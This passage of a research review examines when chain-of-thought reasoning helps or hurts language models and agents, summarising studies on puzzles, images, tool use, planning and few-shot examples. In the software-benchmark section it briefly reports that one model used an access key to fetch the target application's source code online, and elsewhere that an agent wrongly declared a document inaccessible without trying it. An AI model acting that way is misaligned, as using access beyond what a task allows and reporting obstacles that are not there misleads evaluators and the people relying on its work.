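With 50 cases, each score has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the gains of 34 points or more are far larger than chance would produce, but the changes for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna are not. Apart from the smallest Qwen, all the models scored 62% to 71% with written steps. Their direct scores ranged from 13% to 69%, so those that scored lowest when answering directly gained the most.

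Chain of thought often hurt when a model had to come up with an explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna's score for proposing mechanisms in materials science fell from 76.7% to 64.7%. This may be partly chance, since its direct score had a standard deviation of 7 points across the three samples. Gemma 4 E4B's score fell from 40.0% to 2.7% on a dataset where the task is to supply a missing logical hypothesis. That drop is too large to be chance, but only exact matches count as correct on this dataset, so the format of the answers may have caused it.

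Step-by-step reasoning does not always improve correctness, even on questions with chained premises. On ProofWriter, which also requires exact matches, chain of thought raised Gemma 4 E2B's score from 15.3% to 52.7% but lowered the larger E4B's from 39.3% to 17.3%. A model can also produce useful reasoning that its final answer does not reflect. In one murder mystery, GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning described the culprit as a likely suspect, but its final answer named someone else.

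### Questions about images

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models without special training in reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 12 tasks that combine images and text. Most datasets contributed 200 questions, and each model answered each question once in each mode.

On average, chain of thought raised scores by 6.1 points in mathematics, 4.9 on questions that involve several images and 2.9 in science. It lowered scores by 4.8 points at counting objects, 4.6 at locating a described object in a picture and 3.3 on questions that require general knowledge about a picture. On logical and algorithmic puzzles, it tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones.

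Jin and colleagues report no significance tests. One model's score on 200 questions has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so a change of 5 points in a single model could easily be due to chance. The averages over 14 models are steadier, but they depend on the same 200 or so questions. The gains in mathematics, science and multi-image questions are more convincing because they appeared in almost every model.

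A plausible reason for the losses is that the model misreads the picture and then reasons from the mistake. In one counting example, a Qwen model listed seven objects and answered seven, but the picture contained nine. Jin and colleagues also broke problems into smaller questions, and the models were on average 20 points less accurate on questions that required looking at the image than on text-only questions. As a chain of thought went on, the models rechecked the image less, and their attention shifted from the image to their own text.

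Reasoning can still help on visual tasks. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested models on sorting astronomical observations into five classes, with 1,500 cases per run. Thinking improved accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen3.5 model, and each gain was more than four standard errors. This is much stronger evidence of a benefit outside mathematics than *BrainBench* provides. The result may be better than Jin and colleagues' because these models are newer and can run in a thinking mode, or because the tasks differ.

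### What predicts a gain

Of the predictors of when step-by-step reasoning helps, the number of dependent steps has been tested most directly. When Wan and colleagues varied the number of lookups in otherwise similar questions, the gain from chain of thought in short contexts grew with every extra lookup. Sprague and colleagues, however, found no overall gain on MuSiQue, even though its questions also combine several facts. They also suggest that the gain on StrategyQA was small because each of the several steps in its questions is easy to carry out.

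This suggests that step-by-step reasoning also helps more when a question depends on exact intermediate results. The experiment on planning and execution supports this, because much of the gain came from working through calculations. But none of these studies varied how exact the intermediate results were while keeping the number of steps fixed, so the effect of exactness itself is still an inference.

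*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that difficulty may matter more than whether a problem is numerical. It examined how strongly written steps influence the answer, which is different from how much they improve accuracy. Difficulty accounted for more than 96% of the variation its statistical model explained, and the distinction between numbers and text for less than 3%. The study measured difficulty by ranking groups of benchmark questions, with multi-step arithmetic as the hardest, so difficulty partly overlaps with the number of exact steps.

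Several studies found that step-by-step reasoning improves correctness less when direct answering already scores close to perfect. In *SyntaxBench*, thinking made essentially no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four nearly solved character-level tasks, and it made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that reasoning is largely unnecessary on easier datasets.

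Part of this effect is arithmetic, since a model that already answers most questions correctly has little room to improve. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B's rate of exact matches on 2,417 examples rose from 96.1% to 97.6% with thinking on. The model could have gained at most 3.9 points, so the 1.5-point rise removed more than a third of its errors. Whether that justifies the extra computation and delay depends on how much an error matters. The paper's main experiments kept thinking off for those two reasons.

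The effect of step-by-step reasoning can also differ between models on the same task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts were facing. With thinking, Grok improved from 64.1% to 96.6%, while GPT fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. This fits the idea that models with high direct scores have little room to improve, but the models also differ in other ways, and no study here varied the direct score on its own.

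A direct score near zero is a less reliable sign that thinking won't help. The questions may be too hard for the model even with written steps. All eight models got three *BrainBench* questions wrong in every run, including those with thinking on. But the smallest Qwen model's score on NeuLR rose from 3.3% to 37.3% with written steps, so a very low direct score can also mean that a model can do the individual steps but can't combine them in a single pass. A developer has to try both modes on a sample of the questions to find out which applies.

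## When does reasoning before each action help or harm an agent?

A model that answers a question in one call has only the prompt and its own reasoning to work with, but an agent can also find things out by acting. If it is unsure whether a function accepts negative numbers, it can reason through the code or run the function on one. Running it often takes less work and shows what the function does, whereas reasoning may reach the wrong conclusion.

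The two sources of information also affect each other. Reasoning can help an agent identify the one test worth running, but mistaken reasoning can lead it to skip a test it needed. The overall benefit of reasoning can therefore be small. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) reports that on BALROG, a difficult benchmark for agents, reasoning models have shown only marginal gains over models that produce the next action immediately.

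### The reasoning-action dilemma

At each step, an agent can act and receive feedback, or reason about what various actions would probably do. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use essential feedback. By this definition, an agent can overthink without writing much, for example by acting on a guess it could have checked.

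They looked for three patterns:

- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning future steps and makes little progress on the task.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues several actions at once, although each depends on the result of the one before.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent ends the task because of what it predicts would happen, without checking.

The researchers ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for an agent to fix. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score about 4,000 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without information about whether each fix had worked. Scores up to 3 meant the agent interacted appropriately with its environment, and scores of 8 or more meant it ignored feedback completely. Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

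Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and other models 2.2. The paper's introduction describes the reasoning models' scores as nearly three times as high, but these averages differ by a factor of only 1.6. Models with higher scores fixed fewer issues. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others.

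This correlation doesn't establish that overthinking caused the failures. An agent that is already failing sees more errors and may respond with more planning. Giving up early also counts as overthinking, and it usually means the agent failed. The link between reasoning training and overthinking is weaker in models of the same size. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had an overthinking score of 2.28, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same number of parameters but no reasoning training. But in a comparison of smaller model families, the reasoning models averaged 6.7 and the ordinary ones 5.0.

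The overthinking score is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort, so it overthought slightly less when it used more reasoning tokens. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge could only assess its actions. At high effort, o1 also fixed more issues (29.1% against 21.0%), but it cost $1,400 instead of $400.

How o1 called its tools made more difference than its reasoning effort. With native function calling, a built-in structured format for tool calls, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of the apparent overthinking may therefore have been trouble with the text format it otherwise had to use. On a separate test of function calling over several turns, the same change raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, and Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the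 format explains all of the larger gain.

The score was useful for choosing between runs. When the researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the run with less overthinking, it fixed 27.3% of issues for $800. With three runs, it fixed 30.3% for $1,200, about the same as one run at high effort.

### When deliberation improves the actions

Several studies found that agents that reason more before acting need fewer actions. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to solve problems using tools such as a code interpreter. Some agents wrote little before each call and called tools often (the "reactive mode"), while others reasoned longer and made fewer calls (the "deliberative mode").

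The highest-scoring agents were consistently deliberative, and more than 70% of their tool calls succeeded, a substantially higher rate than for reactive agents. The deliberative agents also made fewer calls, even though training included a small reward for using tools. But the agents also differed in base models and training methods, and a more capable model may simply plan better and need less help.

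*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison by turning thinking on and off in the same models. In the system tested, an orchestrator model breaks a question into smaller tasks and passes them to sub-agents that search the web, run code or read files. The orchestrator and sub-agents were all versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. When the orchestrator was allowed to think, average tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, and accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions that mostly require tools, rose from 12.7% to 23.0%.

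One GAIA question asked for a line of dialogue from an online video. When run without thinking, the orchestrator called a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. When run with thinking, it detected that the tool was missing and found the line with a single web search.

An agent can make fewer tool calls without using its tools any better. On AIME, a mathematics competition, orchestrator thinking raised accuracy from 20.0% to 55.0%, but tool calls fell to zero. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.6% while total calls fell from 72 to 5. Most of these gains must have come from ordinary reasoning on exam questions, so they are weak evidence about how thinking affects actions.

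Reasoning may also make an agent's output more reliable. Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025), in *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, tested an agent that plans radiation treatment for tumours that have spread to the brain. The agent adjusts the settings of the planning software, receives the calculated dose and tries again, for up to ten rounds. On the records of 41 past patients, a version with a reasoning model produced 25 outputs that the software could not read (a median of 0 per patient), while a version with a non-reasoning model produced 122 (a median of 3).

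Both versions met the clinical criteria for covering the tumour and protecting nearby organs. Both improved after a physicist's standard prompt to match the dose more closely to the tumour's shape. The reasoning version came closer to the human plans but took about three times as long per plan. However, the two versions used different models, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1-70B, which differ in much more than reasoning. For instance, the fivefold difference in format errors could come from their training on structured output.

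### Maximum effort on software tasks

A larger comparison used newer models, but it compared effort settings and not reasoning alone. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) gave agents 20 requests for new features in a web application called Fizzy. Each agent attempted every request three times at its default effort and three times at a higher setting, for 60 runs per setting.

| Model | Effort | Solved (%) | Total cost | Minutes per run |
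|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 35 → 53 | $150 → $398 | 9 → 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0 → 27 | $1.69 → $29 | 3 → 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 18 → 28 | $45 → $221 | 11 → 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 10 → 20 | $158 → $782 | 12 → 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 25 → 32 | $591 → $902 | 24 → 33 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high → max | 12 → 17 | $23 → $33 | 27 → 39 |
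| Grok 4.6 | high → extra high | 15 → 17 | $254 → $395 | 17 → 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 32 → 32 | $548 → $1,146 | 23 → 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 28 → 23 | $175 → $191 | 27 → 25 |

The DeepSeek figures come from a second round of tests. In the first, the model scored 37% at maximum effort, but in many runs it had used an access key to search for Fizzy's source code online. Kryukov and colleagues closed this loophole before the second round.

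If the 60 runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be roughly 6 to 9 points for most models. Luna's rise from 0 to 16 solved runs is far too large to be chance, and Astra's gain of 18 points is about two standard errors. Gemini's fall from 17 to 14 could easily be chance. The three runs it lost were on requests it had solved in only two of three attempts at medium effort.

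The effort setting also changed the amount of reasoning by different amounts across models. At higher effort, OpenAI's models used about three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per step, while the increase was about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and only 3% for Gemini. The Gemini result is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of more reasoning. Opus did reason more, but its gain could be due to chance.

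Even the large gains may not come from reasoning itself. Luna may have improved at maximum effort because it checked its work more. It took 90 steps per run, up from 19 at its default setting, and ran the application's tests five times as often. Claude Fable 5.1 took twice as long at maximum effort but still failed the same requests on the same checks.

### How reasoning spoils a tool call

In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how tool calls go wrong. Their benchmark has 200 tasks that an agent must solve with tools while obeying, on average, seven kinds of constraint, such as a maximum number of calls or a required order. They ran nine models with thinking on and off, three times each, and counted the tasks solved without breaking any constraint.

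Thinking raised this score for seven of the nine models, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 had the highest score, at 18.2% with thinking and 16.0% without. With thinking, Kimi K2.5 fell from 10.7% to 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 15.5% to 14.8%, but only Kimi's drop is larger than the model's usual variation between runs. OpenAI's o3 hardly changed, perhaps because its reasoning was never fully off, a known problem with the company's older reasoning models.

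Ye and colleagues attribute the two declines to overthinking and describe a case of each. In one, Kimi had to find the location of a clash, and the question mentioned Israel and Palestine. Kimi found the answer without thinking by trying the two names in turn, but with thinking it tried to infer other locations and never found it.

Opus had to correct a query that returned nothing. Without thinking, it adjusted the parameters after the first failure and succeeded. With thinking, it changed several parameters at once on every attempt, including some that had been right, and failed. Changing several things at once makes feedback less useful because the agent can't tell which change mattered.

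Extended reasoning can also make a model persist in a mistake. For example, Seed-2.0-Pro received explicit feedback that it had to call certain tools in parallel, but it reasoned that it had already called one of them and did not need to again, so it never retrieved the information. Even so, four of the nine models, including Opus, corrected noticeably more of their errors with thinking on.

Thinking can reduce one kind of error and increase another. With thinking, GPT-5.1 stayed within the limits on particular tools more often, but it also exceeded the limit on total calls more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that it planned its use of the restricted tools more carefully but also explored more.

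Żywot and colleagues found three related failures in their orchestrator, all on questions that it had answered correctly without thinking:

- **Skipped tools:** it worked through a computation in its own reasoning, reached a wrong answer with confidence and never ran the code that would have given the right one.
- **Corrupted queries:** it already had a strong belief about part of the question, so it searched for confirmation of that belief instead of the answer.
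- **Premature closure:** it decided that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it, and returned a disclaimer in place of the one-word answer.

In each case, the orchestrator relied on its own conclusion when a single tool call could have tested it. These are individual examples, and neither study reports how often each failure occurs. In Żywot and colleagues' system, orchestrator thinking raised the GAIA score by about 10 points, so it must have prevented many more errors there than it caused.

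### Planners and executors

Many agent systems have a planner, which decides what to do next, and executors, which carry out the steps. Żywot and colleagues turned thinking on separately for the orchestrator, their system's planner, and for the sub-agents. The table shows accuracy in percent, including on MuSiQue's multi-fact questions.

| Where thinking was on | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
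| Nowhere | 12.7 | 42.4 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 |
| Both | 24.8 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 15.0 |

Most of the gain came from thinking in the orchestrator. Once the orchestrator was thinking, adding thinking to the sub-agents brought at most 1.8 points. On GAIA, the score rose by 3.1 points, or about five questions, with sub-agent thinking, although the paper describes it as harmful there. On MuSiQue, thinking helped as much in the sub-agents as in the orchestrator.

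The added time differed more clearly. Thinking in the orchestrator added only 0.6 seconds per question on average, because it reduced the number of tool calls. Thinking in the sub-agents added 6.1 seconds, because it lengthened every call without eliminating any. The size of the sub-agents also mattered little when the orchestrator was thinking. GAIA scores were 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with sub-agents of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

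Longer deliberation, however, seems to have lowered the score of the research agent in *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The agent's planner retrieves similar past cases before it divides up a task. On GAIA, the agent scored 70.9% with a fast planner, GPT-4.1, and 63.0% with a slower one that deliberates at length.

Planning clearly helped in *Memento*, even without the past cases. On a collection of seven question sets, a language model judged that 60.7% of answers matched the reference when the executor had search tools but no planner, and 72.2% when a planner was added. A planner can therefore be valuable without a long chain of thought, since a short written plan is already a form of explicit reasoning.

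The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Żywot and colleagues compared one small planner with thinking on and off, whereas *Memento* compared different planners, so some of its gap may come from other differences between the models. *Memento* also used o3, a strong reasoning model, as its executor on GAIA. When the executor can reason through a subtask itself, the planner may only need to divide the work clearly. Żywot and colleagues' sub-agents did little reasoning, which left more for the orchestrator to work out.

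A similar division appears in robots and simulated bodies. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that see through a camera in a simulated home and choose how far to move or turn. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus to think before every action improved their success at describing the scene and planning the stages of a household task. It reduced their success at alignment (turning the camera until a visible object is in the centre) and at walking to an object in view.

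Reasoning models can be good at precise movement, even though extra thinking before each movement made two of them worse at it. In Peng and colleagues' comparison of 15 models, the best at both skills was o3, a reasoning model. It succeeded in 64.2% of alignment tasks, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training. Peng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning adds needless complexity to simple movements, but this may not fully explain the decline.

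### How often to plan

ReAct, a widely used prompting method, has the model reason before each action. An agent could instead write a plan, follow it for several steps and write a new one only when the situation changes.

Paglieri and colleagues express this as a comparison of benefit and cost. The benefit of planning at a given moment is the expected improvement in future reward from replacing the old plan with a new one:

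A = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the plan from its current situation, and E is the average over the new plans it might write. The cost has three parts:

C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first two are the tokens and the time that planning takes. The third is the harm from changing plans too often, such as walking back and forth between two goals. They model it as

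C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. If Q is 0.6, an agent that plans at every step has a noise cost of 0.4k, and one that plans at every fourth step has a cost of 0.1k. With perfect plans, there would be no such cost. The agent should plan when A is greater than C. Since an old plan gradually stops fitting the situation, A tends to grow as the agent acts, and it jumps after a surprise.

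Paglieri and colleagues tested fixed planning schedules with Llama 3.3 70B in two simulated environments. In the first, the agent searches a network of points and sees only its immediate surroundings. In the second, a survival game called Crafter that is similar to Minecraft, the agent gathers resources and makes tools. One agent never planned and output only its actions. Others planned at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on. The researchers ran each schedule 100 times in each environment.

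In both environments, planning at an intermediate frequency clearly did better than never planning or planning at every step, even though planning at every step used the most tokens. This result is especially useful because the comparison kept the same model and changed only how often it planned. However, this was an ordinary prompted model, and one trained to reason between actions might have a different best frequency.

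That frequency also differs between tasks, so any fixed schedule is a compromise. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide when to plan. It first learned from 1,024 Crafter games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It imitated these games better when the training data included the plans than when the data contained only the same actions.

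They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the game's reward, which can include a deduction for the tokens spent on planning. The agent learned to write a plan, follow it and replace it when necessary. It needed fewer games to learn than an agent trained in the same way without plans, and it reached difficult goals more consistently. It could also follow plans written by a person, which enabled it to collect diamonds and complete the game, neither of which it could do alone.

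### The cost of feedback

How much reasoning an action deserves should depend on what a mistake costs. Suppose that an agent repairs a fault in 50% of attempts when it acts at once and in 80% when it reasons first, and that the reasoning takes as long as two attempts. If a reliable test shows whether each repair worked, and the attempts are independent, three quick attempts succeed

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

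of the time. They take as long as one careful attempt, so acting quickly is slightly better. If the agent has only one attempt, reasoning first is better by 30 points.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands a request is likely to repeat the mistake, as Fable did on the Fizzy requests it kept failing. Quick retries therefore help less than this calculation suggests, unless the feedback also shows the agent what went wrong.

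The studies mostly fit this account, although none of them varied how easily agents could get feedback while keeping the task the same. In *CCTU*, many tasks limited the number of calls, so agents could do little trial and error, and thinking helped most of the models. In the camera-alignment task, every turn of the camera produced a new image showing how far off the agent still was. Reasoning about the exact angle in advance was less useful there because the agent could correct it on the next turn, within a limit of 15 steps.

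An agent can get some information only from its environment, such as whether a web page will load or what a file contains. Reasoning is then useful for deciding what to look up and what to do with the result. In one GAIA question, the agent had to find which shop in a spreadsheet had the lowest ratio of revenue to rent. Żywot and colleagues' orchestrator opened the file correctly with and without thinking, but only with thinking did it plan, before opening it, to divide each shop's revenue by its rent, and it answered correctly only with thinking.

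### Training to think and act together

Whether an agent can balance thought and action also depends on its training. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ability to reason alone did not carry over to working with tools before it was trained to use them. It scored 63.3% on the 2024 AIME problems without tools, but only 17.9% with them. After they trained it on recorded examples of successful tool use and then with reinforcement learning, it scored 72.6% with tools.

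Training a model only to reason can even make this harder. Yu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that already wrote long chains of thought. It scored well from the start but rarely called its tools, and the number of calls fell towards zero as training continued. Models of this kind do search the web when a question requires knowledge they lack, so the problem mainly affects tasks they can attempt by reasoning alone.

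Training the thinking model on examples of tool use before reinforcement learning largely solved the problem. The model then called tools regularly and improved much more during reinforcement learning, but it ended up performing only about as well as the version that had started without long reasoning. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the model having to unlearn its habit of solving everything internally while it was learning to use tools.

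## When can examples replace explicit reasoning?

Suppose a shop's assistant turns orders into stock codes, and the shop's code for "two blue mugs" is MUG-BLU-02. A model that answers directly with no examples might write BLUE-MUG-2, which is sensible but wrong. Reasoning step by step wouldn't help, because nothing in the request shows how the shop writes its codes. Now suppose the prompt also contains two past orders:

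- three red plates: PLA-RED-03
- one green bowl: BOW-GRE-01

The model can now get the code right without writing any steps, because it only has to follow the pattern.

The two cases show the code's format (capital letters, hyphens and two digits). They also show how to turn an order into a code, with the item first, then the colour, then the quantity. A closer case would leave the model even less to do. If the prompt contained "two blue plates: PLA-BLU-02", the model could copy the code and change three letters.

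Examples therefore help most when the model lacks information about what a correct answer looks like, while written steps help most when it has that information but can't do the whole computation in a single pass. Many tasks involve some of both difficulties.

### Learning a pattern from examples

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on tasks where models must infer a rule mainly from examples. The nine datasets contain 8,594 questions. Each prompt gave 2 to 14 examples with answers but no reasoning, followed by a new input. To get direct answers, the prompt required a fixed format with no explanation. Ariel and colleagues found that answer-only examples also discourage unrequested reasoning, so most of these responses probably did give the answer without reasoning first.

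The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid of symbols | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| MiniARC | The same, with small grids | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| 1D-ARC | The same, with single rows | 41.3 | 34.9 |
| SCAN | Turn commands into action sequences | 62.8 | 60.0 |
| MiniSCAN | Translate between invented languages | 20.9 | 17.2 |
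| COGS | Turn sentences into a formal notation | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| SALT | Translate English into an invented language | 37.7 | 34.2 |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 |
| RAVEN | Complete a row of symbols | 17.3 | 7.4 |

Direct answering had a higher average score than chain of thought on every dataset. Chain of thought scored higher in only 16 of the 142 pairings of a model with a dataset. More elaborate reasoning prompts, including ReAct, scored even lower on average. On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of examples, the advantage of direct answering grew as they increased it from 3 to 15.

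On SCAN, direct answering did better for 12 of the 16 models. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.1 | 87.2 | −5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.9 | 81.7 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 82.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.1 | 88.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.6 | 41.0 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.6 | 38.6 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.0 | 57.4 | +6.4 |

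Each score is based on about 1,000 questions, so DeepSeek-V3's loss is far too large to be due to chance. The gains for Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini are probably real too, but neither model gained consistently. GPT-4o mini did worse with chain of thought on all eight other datasets.

The direct answers were often poor in absolute terms. The best model on ARC got only 17% right, so a developer could not have relied on either mode there. The study is good evidence that asking these models to explain a pattern made them worse at following it, but the examples were enough for reliable direct answers only on SCAN, and only for some models.

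### Why written steps got in the way

Zheng and colleagues argue that models are better at imitating a pattern than at describing it. Chain of thought requires them to describe the pattern, which they often do wrongly. It also puts a long stretch of text between the examples and the answer, which makes the pattern harder to imitate.

To test the effect of distance alone, six models were asked to write irrelevant text before answering, either by reciting one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or by counting down from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. The one exception was counting down on COGS, where models often refused to count from 200 or 400. On MiniARC and COGS, the irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, even when it was longer, so something in the reasoning itself must also have lowered accuracy.

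Next, they removed the final answer from each model's own reasoning and placed the rest before the examples, so that nothing separated the examples from the new answer. Accuracy rose well above ordinary chain of thought but stayed below direct answering, which also suggests that distance explains only part of the loss.

They then tested finding a rule and applying it separately. On List Function and MiniSCAN, models were consistently worse at working out the rule from examples than at applying the correct rule when the prompt stated it. This helps reconcile the results with the large gains from chain of thought in mathematics, where a model usually knows the rules of arithmetic and needs written steps to apply them.

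Models sometimes reached the right answer in spite of their reasoning. In one List Function problem, the hidden rule was to keep everything after the first zero:

- [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] becomes [41, 0, 89]
- [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22]
- [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] becomes [53, 73]

The new list was [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the rule depended on whether each number was larger than the next, and gave a short program that would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40]. But the model's final answer was [53, 40, 93], which is correct.

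With chain of thought, models answered 16.7% of MiniSCAN cases correctly, but they found and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an unwritten process, similar to direct answering, often produces the correct answer when the written reasoning fails. Among the correct chain-of-thought answers, cases where the model's rule was wrong but its direct answer was right were 7.5 times as common on List Function, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN, as cases where the rule was right but the direct answer was wrong. This evidence is indirect, because a model that succeeds in a separate direct attempt may have reached its chain-of-thought answer in another way.

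Explicit reasoning seems to reduce accuracy less in models trained to reason. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, against 26.5% for direct answers from DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size. R1 did better on MiniARC and RAVEN but worse on COGS. The reasoning models in this comparison generated about 40 times as many tokens as the models that answered directly. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at working out a rule through written reasoning.

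### Varying examples and reasoning together

In *SyntaxBench*, examples replaced thinking on one task. Qwen3.6-27B had to say whether each of 800 strings was a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking off** | 91.9 | 89.9 | 95.2 |
| **Thinking on** | 95.5 | 81.9 | 88.6 |

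Thinking without examples added 3.6 points, and four examples without thinking added 3.3. Both gains are about three standard errors. Combining thinking with four examples gave worse results than using neither. With the four examples in the prompt, the model got about 55 strings right only when thinking was off, and about 2 right only when it was on.

Almost all the extra errors were missed palindromes. With four examples, the model recognised 91% of real palindromes with thinking off and 77% with it on. The researchers suggest that reasoning adds distracting variation to a task the model can already do, but they did not test this. A single example lowered accuracy in both modes, so a developer who tried one and stopped would have concluded that examples don't help.

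Gemma 4 31B showed no such difference, but this result is harder to interpret because the usage records show an average of zero thinking tokens even with thinking on. The model may not have been thinking, or the records may be faulty, since they also show zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, which ran only in thinking mode. The benefit of examples is clearer. With thinking nominally on, four examples raised Gemma's accuracy at counting the characters in a word from 87.8% to 96.2%.

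In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for examples on a practical programming task. They asked models to rate from 0 to 4 whether a piece of Java code implements a particular algorithm, such as binary search, and counted ratings above a threshold as a yes. The examples were two correct implementations of the algorithm with their ratings.

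The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of real implementations that the model found.

| | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Direct, two examples | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Chain of thought, no examples | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Seconds per piece of code, two examples | not available | 0.48 | 0.55 |
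| Seconds per piece of code, chain of thought | not available | 21.64 | 6.67 |

Prompting with two examples scored higher than chain of thought for all three models, and for Llama it was 45 times as fast. Without examples, the models answered yes too often, and the examples seem to have clarified what should count as a yes. GPT-4o mini found 91% of real implementations with and without examples, but the share of its yes answers that were right rose from 64% to 73%. Using eight examples instead of two raised the scores by at most another 0.01 and roughly doubled the time.

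Neumüller and colleagues tested chain of thought only on a reduced dataset because it was so slow. This dataset left out 90% of the non-matching code for two of the seven algorithms, which gave the models fewer chances to produce false positives. That should have favoured chain of thought for Llama and Mixtral, whose other two conditions used the full dataset, but it still did worse. For GPT-4o mini, all three conditions used the reduced dataset. However, the researchers limited the reasoning to 300 tokens, which may have made chain of thought less accurate. They never combined chain of thought with examples, so their results don't show whether reasoning would add anything once examples are in the prompt. All three models date from 2024.

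Researchers had run the full two-by-two design on agents by 2023. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2023), in *Pangu-Agent*, tested seven models on six tasks, three times each. In their combined condition, the examples contained reasoning steps as well as answers. The scores for GPT-3.5 were:

| Task | Neither | Reasoning only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32.8 | 25.8 | 45.3 | 40.5 |
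| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.2 | 17.8 | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 22.5 | 6.9 | 34.4 | 38.9 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid) | 28.3 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 50.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 4.7 | 24.7 | 12.7 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.2 | 65.8 | 35.0 | 66.4 |

GPT-3.5 scored highest on HotpotQA and HumanEval when given examples alone. HumanEval requires answers in a strict format, which may be why examples helped and asking for reasoning without examples lowered the score so much. On the three tasks that required a series of actions, GPT-3.5 did best with both examples and explicit reasoning. Averaged over all six tasks, all seven models did better with both than with examples alone.

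Examples can do harm, as the GSM8K result shows. Without examples, GPT-3.5 usually wrote out its working without being asked. Answer-only examples led it to skip the working, and its score fell by half. Christianos and colleagues found that all seven models scored much lower on GSM8K with answer-only examples than in the combined condition.

### Reusing past solutions

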